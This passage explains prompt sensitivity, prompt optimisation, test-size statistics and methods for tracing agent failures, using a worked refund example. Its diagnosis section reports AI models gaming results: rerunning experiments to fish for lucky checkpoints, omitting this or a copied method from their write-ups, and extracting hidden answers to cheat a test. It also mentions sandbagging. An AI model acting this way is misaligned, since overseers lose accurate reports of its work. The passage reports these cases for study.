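Asking a model for extra output along with a judgement can change the judgement. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a description of a programming task and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the description. The simplest prompt required only a yes or no, while a three-part prompt also required an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

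Jin and Chen suspected that asking for a correction made the models assume there was something to correct. They therefore wrote a replacement prompt that asks the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model accepted.

| Model | Test set | Yes or no only | Three-part prompt | Comparison prompt |
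|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4 | 11.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 63.7 | 30.9 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 62.5 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1 | 53.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 66.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 72.5 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 56.9 | 55.3 | 62.7 |
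| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QuixBugs | 80.0 | 75.0 | 82.5 |

GPT-4o scored 32 to 41 percentage points lower with the three-part prompt, while the other two models lost at most 11. The comparison prompt beat the yes-or-no prompt in seven of the nine rows. But every program that counted towards these scores was correct, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The results show how often each prompt causes false alarms, but they don't measure whether it helps a model find real faults.

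The company could run into the same problem if it asks the model to check each refund and correct any mistakes. The model might start changing refunds that were already right. To find out, the company needs to test the prompt on both correct and incorrect refunds.

### Rewording the request or asking for something else

Better wording sometimes recovers only part of what a model can do. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B lists of 15 words and asked for every word that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. They scored its answers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when the model includes wrong words or misses right ones.

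The original wording scored 0.475, and three rewrites scored between 0.460 and 0.572. The model scored 0.761 when it judged the words one at a time, so the best rewrite closed about a third of the gap. The results were similar when the model wrote tests for programs. Its tests accepted 28.9% of correct programs with the original wording and only 50.5% with the best rewrite.

Chen and colleagues got far better results on the word lists when they asked the same model to write a short program that checks whether a word meets the rule. They ran the program on each list, and the score was 0.999. Letting a model reason first can have a similar effect. It raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.673 to 0.976. Reasoning was less dependable for writing tests, where it helped Claude Opus 4.8 a lot but didn't help GPT-5.1.

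The program works because the rule about double letters is easy to state exactly. No short program can decide whether a customer's story is believable, but some of the refund policy is as mechanical as the word rules. The company could ask the model for the dates in each letter and have a program compare them, instead of asking the model to list all complaints outside the 30-day limit.

### Variation that comes from the scoring

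Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it only by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The standard deviation across the prompt versions was 28 percentage points, but it fell to 0.5 points when a model judge read the written answers instead.

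In mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as a model judge's. Rigid scoring creates false differences between prompts because one version may lead the model to write "B" and another to write out the full answer, and a program that accepts only "B" marks the second wrong.

Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. People marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the prompt. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some versions and wrong under others. The models always picked the top-scoring token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. If a new wording corrects one of the company's refunds but makes another wrong, average accuracy stays the same but the total can change.

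Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small judges with two versions of the same grading instructions. On eight of ten questions, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same answer under both versions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. The sample is very small, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking an answer against a known one, as Hua and colleagues' judge did. Even so, a company that uses a model judge should keep the judge's prompt fixed while comparing its own prompts.

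### Whether a suitable prompt exists

People would need less trial and error if a program could quickly find a suitable prompt or show that none exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied mathematically whether a program could do this. They use "prompt" for the fixed text that comes before every question, so the company's rules would be the prompt and each batch of complaints would be a question. They define a task as a finite set of questions with their right answers.

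If a model gives the right answer with probability p, its loss on that question is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and certainty gives zero. A prompt solves the task if the average loss is no higher than a chosen limit. The prompt's length is also limited to a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, such as ten times the square of that length.

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the prompt and measuring the loss. It is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any such problem. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a task and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that a suitable prompt exists only if the puzzle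 has a solution. The result holds even for a task with a single question.

Some tasks provably have no suitable prompt. For certain questions and a certain loss limit, every transformer fails to reach the limit for at least one possible set of right answers, whatever prompt of the permitted length it receives. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more similar as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't give them very different answers.

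This seems to conflict with *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt and enough steps. The prompt encodes a program, and the transformer carries it out while recording each step in its output.

The two results are compatible because they concern different transformers. Qiu and colleagues designed theirs to run programs and assumed exact arithmetic. It can also give all its attention, the weight a transformer places on earlier tokens, to the tokens it needs. In Yu and colleagues' version, every earlier token gets some attention, so a very long prompt can leave too little for the question. Qiu and colleagues show that prompts can in principle direct their fixed model to do any computation, but commercial models are different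 from it.

Neither proof has much bearing on an ordinary search. NP-completeness rules out a fast method that always works, unless every problem in NP has one, but other methods may still usually work on real models, which nobody designed to encode logic puzzles. It also doesn't show that the refund task lacks a suitable prompt. It does mean that the company shouldn't expect any optimiser to prove that no suitable prompt exists, so a failed search still doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

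### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also prove that very short and very long prompts have different weaknesses. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt may affect the beginning of the answer but has little influence on the rest, because the answer's own tokens come to outnumber the prompt's. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10 prompts of ten tokens but 100,000^500 answers of 500 tokens, so most of those answers can't have a prompt of their own.

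A prompt far longer than the answer can overwhelm the question. Two questions of the same length that end in the same token then get almost the same answer. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers.

These theorems describe what happens as lengths keep growing. We can't tell from them whether 2,000 tokens of instructions are too many for a one-page report, and a real model might start to ignore the question only at lengths far greater than anyone uses.

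A small experiment with 90 problems from a mathematics competition illustrates the theory, though it doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length. The short prompt was an instruction to write a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a hint condensed from the answer to the problem being solved, and the long prompt contained the hints for all 90. The table shows how many problems each model solved on its first attempt.

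| Model | No prompt | Short prompt | Hint for this problem | All 90 hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The hints contained the main ideas of the solutions, so much of the gain comes from giving the models information. Results drop in the last column because models sometimes used a hint for the wrong problem. Models given all 90 hints together still did much better than models given no prompt, so they weren't ignoring the questions. The most useful result for prompt writers is in the second column, where a general request for careful work did not change the number of problems solved.

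### How a program searches for prompts

Automatic optimisers write prompts, test them and use the results to write new ones. Some see only a score. GEPA, an optimiser from 2025 whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses a record of what the model did and written comments on what went wrong. The company could run it on its tuning batches as follows:

1. Divide the tuning batches into a feedback set and a comparison set. Score the original prompt on every comparison batch and put it in a pool.
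2. For each comparison batch, find the prompts in the pool with the highest score. Drop any prompt that adds nothing because others match or beat it wherever it leads. Pick one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more batches.
3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback batches. Save the model's work and add comments, such as "paid for the same kettle twice".
4. Give the prompt, the work and the comments to a language model, and ask it to find the cause of the failures and rewrite the prompt.
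5. Run the new prompt on the same few batches. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the comparison set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the comparison set.

Step 2 stops the search from settling too early on one approach. A prompt that handles duplicates well but often misreads dates may have a poor average score but still score best on a few batches. If the optimiser kept only the prompt with the best average, it would lose the instruction about duplicates. For systems with several prompts, GEPA can also combine parts of two candidates.

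The comments matter because a total that is $60 too high could come from a duplicate, a misapplied rule or an arithmetic mistake, and each would need a different change to the prompt. The optimiser therefore works better if the company's old batches record the correct decision for every complaint. Like Yang and colleagues' requirements-aware optimiser, GEPA can't learn about a problem that never occurs in its test batches.

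The company chose its final prompt because it scored highest on the comparison set, so the company can't use that score to estimate how well the prompt will do next month.

### The luckiest of fifty prompts

Any search that keeps the best-scoring prompt also selects for luck. Suppose the company tries 50 prompts on 20 old batches, and every prompt truly gets the total right 60% of the time. On average, a prompt will get 12 totals right. The best of the 50 will typically get about 17, or 85%.

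Suppose 50 prompts each have a 60% chance of getting any given batch right, and each is tested on 20 batches. The chance that a given prompt gets at least 17 right is 1.6%. If the prompts' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%. The top-scoring prompt's expected score on new batches is still 60%. Its test score overstates this by less if the prompts all tend to fail on the same difficult batches, or if the test is larger. With 200 batches, the top score would be about 68%.

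A small test can also miss a prompt that really is better. If one of the 50 prompts succeeds 75% of the time and the others 60%, the better prompt has the highest score outright after 20 batches only about 16% of the time. After 200 batches, it nearly always does.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used APO to optimise prompts that asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether online comments were hate speech. APO is an older optimiser that edits a prompt in response to its past results and tests the more promising versions on more examples. Some runs scored prompts only on accuracy, while others also favoured natural wording, measured by the probability a language model assigned to the prompt.

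| Source of the prompt | Prompt | Error during tuning | Error on test data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Written by hand | "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5–20.0% | 14.5% |
| Optimised for accuracy alone | A 30-word question listing kinds of group and harmful intent | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Optimised for accuracy and natural wording | "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| The same, with a measure of naturalness learned from earlier prompts | "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | 13.3% | 10.4% |

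The 30-word prompt made about half as many errors as the handwritten one during tuning but did hardly any better on the test data. The plainer prompts did worse during tuning but better on the test data. These are single results on one task, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

Madras and colleagues explain the advantage of plain wording with a bound, a limit that the true error is unlikely to exceed. In its simplest form, the bound is the tuning error plus √((−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m), where m is the number of tuning examples, P is the probability a language model gives the prompt, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 160 examples and δ at 10%, the square-root term adds about 28 percentage points for "Is this hate speech?" and 53 for the 30-word question. Even 28 points is too wide to be much use as a guarantee, but the bound gives a reason to choose the more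 ordinary wording when two prompts have similar scores. There are fewer ordinary prompts, so it is less likely that one of them will score well by chance.

### How many test cases are enough

Yu and colleagues also prove a stricter bound that doesn't assume the prompt is worded naturally. In the worst case, the number of test cases must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. With too few, someone can construct a model and a prompt that succeeds on the test cases but fails on almost all others.

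Their limit on the gap between a prompt's success rate in the test and its true rate is (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N, where L is the maximum length of the prompt in tokens, T is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of test cases. For a 500-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ at 5%, it would take about 4.7 million test cases to bring this limit down to 10 percentage points.

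The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of up to 500 tokens, including meaningless ones, however the company chose among them. If the company settles on one prompt first and then tests it on new batches, the prompt's length doesn't matter, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the same 10-point guarantee with about 185 batches. If the company writes 50 prompts before the test, about 380 batches are enough for the guarantee to cover all of them.

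The company has only 20 batches, and even using all of them for the final test would give a margin of 30 points by the same calculation. But those batches contain 800 complaints. If each complaint has its own call, the company can score 800 refund decisions and estimate step accuracy much more precisely. It still has to keep some complaints out of the prompt search, and it needs separate tests for duplicates because those involve more than one letter.

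### What people do and what skill adds

Developers who add an instruction for each fault they notice search less systematically than an optimiser does. They can fix an obvious omission this way, but they can't tell from a handful of outputs whether a small change helped. The new instruction may also disturb something that worked before, as the request for corrections did in Jin and Chen's test.

Khan's study shows that trial and error can also start from a false problem. Khan began with ten maths problems, and the first version of the marking program misread about 15% of answers. For example, a program that takes the last number in "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" reads 40. Someone who looked only at the scores might have spent hours rewriting a prompt that already worked. Khan fixed the marking and moved on to 100 problems per model. The unexpected reversal in that sample was a difference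 of only two problems, so Khan ran all 1,317 on GPT-5.

On easy tasks, clever wording seems to matter less as models improve. On Khan's 100 problems, the best prompt beat the bare question by nine points on GPT-4o and by two on GPT-5. Khan suggests that prompt engineering may eventually amount to writing clear instructions. That is plausible for school maths, where the question contains everything the model needs. But the complaints task depends on rules that only the company knows, such as how it treats duplicates, and a stronger model can't deduce them.

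Skill still helps in choosing what to ask for. Jin and Chen had models explain their wrong verdicts, noticed that the models were inventing faults, and removed the request that seemed to encourage this. Chen and colleagues replaced a list with a program. An optimiser might find such changes, but a person who understands the work can often test them directly.

The company could divide the job in the same way. Someone who handles refunds should supply the rules, mark the old decisions and add awkward cases such as the two letters about the kettle. An optimiser can then try different wordings on the model the company uses, and repeat the search when that model changes.

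## Why failures are hard to diagnose

It is easier to improve a prompt when someone knows why the last one failed, but a wrong answer seldom shows its own cause. Suppose the company's report again gives a total that is $60 too high. Any of these faults could have produced it:

- The prompt left out the rule about duplicates, so the model paid for the same $60 kettle twice.
- The prompt stated the 30-day limit, but the model dropped it while following nineteen other rules and approved a $60 claim that came too late.
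- The model misread a price of $25 as $85 in the third letter and carried the mistake through to the total.
- The model can't reliably tell a faulty product from a misused one, so it approved a $60 claim that a clerk would have refused.
- The model's total is right, and the clerk who worked out the reference answer overlooked a valid $60 claim.

Adding a sentence about duplicates to the prompt would not fix the misread price, and if the clerk made the mistake, the company should not change the prompt at all. The model could also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though an ordinary refund report contains no evidence of that.

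People often conclude too soon that a model lacks the capability for a task. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 records of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by submitting an apology as its answer. A pass rate alone would have made those refusals look like inability. Those models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, but low scores can still mislead with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers changed two settings, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

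### From a failure back to its cause

The company may not be able to reproduce a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a failed run may reflect a real defect, chance in the sampling, a problem in the environment, or a combination of these. If the company reruns the batch and gets the right total, it can't tell whether the first run was unlucky or the second was lucky. It also can't find the fault just by comparing a bad report with a good one, since two acceptable reports may differ in almost every sentence.

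Mistakes also tend to show up long after they happen. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the faulty line, but an agent can continue from a wrong decision for dozens of steps. Later steps may then look worse than the original mistake because they build on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Someone who judges each step separately will probably blame one of the failed attempts to recover, because they are easy to notice and the click looks harmless.

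Long runs often contain several mistakes. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counted 295 failures in 44 unsuccessful runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and works with files. That is nearly seven per run. The agents recovered from some of them, so a visible mistake is not necessarily the one that made the run fail.

Changing the prompt doesn't settle the question either, because a better result can have several explanations. Suppose the company adds "Count duplicate complaints once" and the total comes out right. The sentence may have supplied the missing rule, or it may have led the model to compare the letters and correct a price it had misread. It may also have had no useful effect, with the correct total due to random variation between runs.

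In a workflow of linked calls, an edit that looks correct in one place can also break an assumption in another, as Ma, Wang and colleagues point out in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026). For example, if the company tells its sorting call to separate "broken on arrival" from "damage", the call that decides refunds may have no rule for the new category.

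### Asking the model what went wrong

The company could ask the model to explain the error, but its explanation may leave out the real cause. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

When the models Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. Their working records showed that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both described their methods in detail, although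 the methods contributed little, so someone who read only the write-ups would have credited the methods with gains that came from luck.

In that case the reasoning tokens were more informative than the final account, but reasoning can leave things out too. Epoch AI later gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human researchers' method during training. Astra based its work on a partial copy of that method without mentioning it. One clue was that Astra had searched the code for the method's name.

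Sometimes there is little reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute found that two of the reasoning models it tested used few reasoning tokens even with reasoning set to "high". None of these cases shows how often written reasoning gives the real cause of a failure. Researchers usually notice that the reasoning left something out only when something else in the record contradicts it, so they may miss many omissions.

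The model's explanation can still suggest what to check. If the explanation is that the model refunded the kettle twice, the company can look for two refunds in the records. Those records are better evidence than the explanation, because a model can write a plausible account of a mistake it didn't make.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a run to fail. The most common test of it is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people have marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The 126 runs by automatically assembled teams average nine steps, and the 58 runs by hand-designed teams average 29.

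*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on part of this collection in October 2026. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model named the right agent and the exact step.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
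| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Judging from the percentages, there were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best and worst models on long runs are four runs apart. The scores for naming the agent look better than they are, because when one agent takes most of the turns, guessing that agent will often be right. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) left this measure out of its tests for that reason.

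Several systems try to do better than a plain request for a diagnosis. AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, turns tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far into specific checks. One check might compare the number of T-shirts an agent reports with the number in the shop's database. A model judge then uses the list of failed checks to pick the first failure from which the run never recovered.

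On 39 failed retail conversations, AgentRx traced the failure to the exact step 42.7% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the same judge without AgentRx's checks and 18.8% for an adapted Who&When method. The checks helped much less on Magentic-One's long runs, where they raised the judge's score from 32.6% to 36.4% at best. People took about 22 minutes to diagnose each run, so even a modestly accurate tool could save a lot of work by suggesting where to look first.

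The people who labelled the retail failures attributed a third of them to missing information about what the user wanted, and AgentRx didn't identify the cause of any of those 13 correctly. Its checks came from the tools, the policy and the run itself, which probably contained no sign of a requirement that nobody had stated. A company that used AgentRx on the duplicate kettle in the complaints task might get a confident diagnosis of some other fault.

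*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps of the failed run, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. It then traces which steps depend on earlier ones and has a model judge, without rerunning the task, whether correcting a suspect step would have led to the right answer.

FALAT found 46.0% of the decisive steps in short runs with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% in long runs with DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier system, found 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models. Judging by the table, leading models now seem to do about as well without FALAT, although the two studies used different numbers of runs. Rafi and colleagues didn't test FALAT with those newer models, so it may still improve the models' results.

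AgentScope, from Bi and colleagues, turns a run into a graph of linked steps and asks a model separate questions about each kind of failure, such as whether an action matched the reasoning before it. The researchers inserted a fault into each of 303 successful runs, so they knew where each failure began. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the faulty step in 31.4% of these runs, while a judge that read each run all at once found it in 3.3%.

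On Who&When, however, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than an older method that examines one step at a time. Both scored 25.4% on short runs, while on long runs AgentScope scored 22.4% and the older method 24.1%. The inserted faults came from the same list of failure types that AgentScope checks for, which may have helped it in the first test. Bi and colleagues also report a score of 77.78% on short runs, but there they count an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the right one, so in a run of ten steps as many as seven answers could qualify.

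### Whether there is one decisive step

Some of the measured errors may be disagreements about which step to blame. According to Bi and colleagues, Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the failure that best explains the outcome. They examined GPT-5.1's answers and found that many of those counted as errors named later steps in the same chain of events.

Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the first mistake didn't cause the failure. The label in the Who&When dataset identified that mistake as the cause, but the coordinating agent had recovered from it by passing the work from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. An engineer who fixed the labeled step would have left the made-up path in place.

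A failure may have no single decisive step. Rafi and colleagues define the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right answer, and they acknowledge that interacting errors can be hard to locate. Suppose the model makes one refund $80 too high and another $20 too low, so the total is $60 too high. Correcting only one refund leaves the total wrong, so the smallest set contains both steps. Correcting only the low refund would increase the error in the total to $80.

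The duplicate kettle causes a different problem, because refusing either claim would correct the total. FALAT would choose the earlier claim, though a clerk would probably pay that one and refuse the repeat. Neither approval broke a rule in the prompt. The actual cause was a rule missing from the prompt before the run began, so a method that must choose a step from the run can't identify it.

### What a model's internal state adds

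A model may contain information about a failure that doesn't appear in its answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues used linear probes on seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a failed run, it represents each step internally as a list of numbers. A linear probe scores the step with a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers fitted the weights on runs in which people had marked the failing step, then took the highest-scoring step in each new run as the probe's answer.

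The probes found 37–48% of the failing steps in short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found 11–24% with the same models. In long runs, the probes found 18–29% and the best prompting method 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had information about the failure but didn't express it reliably, which would make this another elicitation gap.

The main objection is that a trained probe may learn the task itself. Its training examples show which steps caused failures, so it could pick up clues such as which agent usually makes the mistake or how early failures tend to begin. The prompts it was compared with had no such training. A stricter test would train an equally simple classifier on each step's position and agent alone. If that classifier did nearly as well as the probe, the probe's success would be weak evidence about what the model had worked out. The password-locked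 models raised a similar difficulty, because setting their internal state correctly required examples of the model succeeding.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to get the information into the models' answers. They looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens) that focused on the failing step, then fed those heads' most common choice into the heads that most affected the answer. This raised the models' own scores to 22–38% on short runs. The result is better evidence than the probes alone that the information was usable, but the researchers had again used labelled failures, this time to choose the heads.

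SOAP, developed by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, depends less on labels. It compares each step's internal numbers with patterns in failed runs whose faulty steps haven't been marked. Because most steps in those runs are ordinary, an unusual step gets a higher score. SOAP then uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps the suspicious ones depend on, and raises those steps' scores. This is meant to keep it from identifying a conspicuous failed retry as the cause when a less obvious mistake earlier in the run led to the failure.

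With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found 47.6% of the decisive steps in short runs and 34.5% in long ones. The best prompting method with the same model found 39.7% and 21.8%. The researchers used some labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, so it could have learned some of the task from the labels, but a few settings leave much less room for that than a probe's many weights. The company could use such a method even if it couldn't access the internals of the model that wrote its report, because a separate open model can read the record of the run.

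### When the grader is wrong

A diagnosis can also start from a wrong verdict on whether the model succeeded. In the writing test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o and the checking program each judged whether answers followed every instruction. With five instructions, GPT-4o passed 81.5% of the answers and the program passed 57.4%. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%, so at least two-thirds of the answers that GPT-4o passed had broken an instruction.

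The judge also missed more than half of the effect of adding instructions. Going from five instructions to ten lowered the true success rate by 36 percentage points, but the judge's figure fell by only 16. A company that relied on this judge might conclude that the length of its list hardly mattered and look for the problem elsewhere. Checking ten rules in one answer may well overload a judge much as following them overloads the model writing the answer. Giving the judge one rule at a time might help, but a program is a safer way to check a word limit or a required phrase.

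A grader can also accept a right answer that the model reached in the wrong way. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. The model's rate of detected cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The company's test would have the same weakness if the model could open the file with the clerk's totals, because a correct total would then be poor evidence that the model had applied the refund policy.

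### Changing one part at a time

The company can learn more by changing one part of the task and rerunning it than by studying a single failed report. To do this, it needs an old batch of complaints with the correct refund marked for each one. It should first have a second clerk work out the total independently, then test the grader on a few reports with known errors.

Next, the company should run the unchanged prompt about 20 times and save every refund decision and total. If different refunds are wrong each time, the model is probably making random slips. If the same refund is wrong nearly every time, the prompt may lack a rule, the model may have misunderstood one, or the letter may be one of the hard steps that voting can't fix. The company can then try the substitutions in the table.

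| Change | If the error disappears | If the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model one wrongly decided letter with only the refund rules | The model can make the decision, but something in the full task interferes | The rule may be missing or unclear, or the model may be unable to apply it |
| Supply the correct refunds for all 40 complaints and ask for the total and report | The fault was in the refund decisions | The model is adding or reporting them wrongly |
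| Remove the twelve rules of form | Those rules were probably interfering with the refunds | The rules of form are probably not the main cause |
| Add the suspected missing rule about duplicates | The omission was probably the cause | Another fault remains, or the model isn't following the new rule |

Suppose the total is $60 too high in 18 of the 20 runs, and the model approves refunds for both kettle letters in all 18. When the company tests the letters separately, the model approves each one, as the written rules require. It also adds up a list of correct refunds correctly, and removing the rules about form makes no difference. After the company adds the rule about duplicates, the total is right in 19 of 20 runs. The missing rule is a much better explanation for the errors than a lack of arithmetic ability or an overloaded prompt.

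If the model instead decided letter 25 correctly by itself but wrongly in the full batch, something earlier in the batch might be causing the error. The company could replace the model's work on letters 1 to 12 with correct results and see whether letter 25 came out right. It could narrow the 24 earlier letters down to one in about five rounds by halving the range of suspects each time. This assumes that a single letter is responsible and that the error recurs often enough to test.

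These substitutions can unintentionally shorten the context, because correct results may be shorter than the model's own work. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the history the same length while they varied its errors. Similarly, when the company removes the rules of form, it could replace them with harmless text of about the same length. If the errors disappear when the rules are removed but return when the harmless text is added, the length of the prompt is probably the problem.

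FlowFixer, a repair system built by Ma and colleagues, tests its diagnoses in a similar way. It identifies the part of a workflow that seems responsible, proposes changes, rejects any that are likely to break other parts, and then runs the repaired workflow. It repaired 71.3% of the failures in their test. A successful repair is the strongest evidence for a diagnosis when the workflow had been failing consistently. If the company's old prompt already gets the total right 60% of the time, one correct run after a change is very weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

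### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old prompt gets the total right in 12 of 20 runs (60%) and a new one does so in 15 of 20 (75%). These results don't settle which prompt is better. If both prompts had a true success rate of 67.5%, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would still occur in about 40% of such comparisons. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points worse to 44 points better for the new prompt.

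Testing both prompts on the same 20 batches helps because it removes differences in difficulty between batches, but it still wouldn't settle this case. At best, the new prompt would correct three batches and spoil none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

To plan a larger test, the company can estimate the number of runs per prompt, n, from the two true success rates it wants to tell apart:

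n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 60% and 75%, n is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 runs per prompt. To detect an improvement half as large, from 60% to 67.5%, the company would need about 640 runs per prompt.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the company runs one batch 150 times, it learns how the prompts perform on that batch, which may not resemble next month's. Spreading the runs over all 20 old batches would give a better estimate, although repeated runs of the same batch are still less informative than runs on new batches. The model version also has to stay the same throughout.

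Testing many explanations again risks selecting for luck. If the company tries five changes that do nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will seem to work. The company should therefore retest any promising change on runs it didn't use in the first test.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If the old prompt fails five times out of five and a changed one succeeds five times out of five, a split that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if the change had no effect. The company should therefore test changes that could make a big difference, such as supplying all 40 correct refunds, before small changes in wording. It should also compare individual refund decisions, because the effect of a change that reliably corrects letter 25 may be obvious after a few runs, even when other mistakes keep the total wrong.
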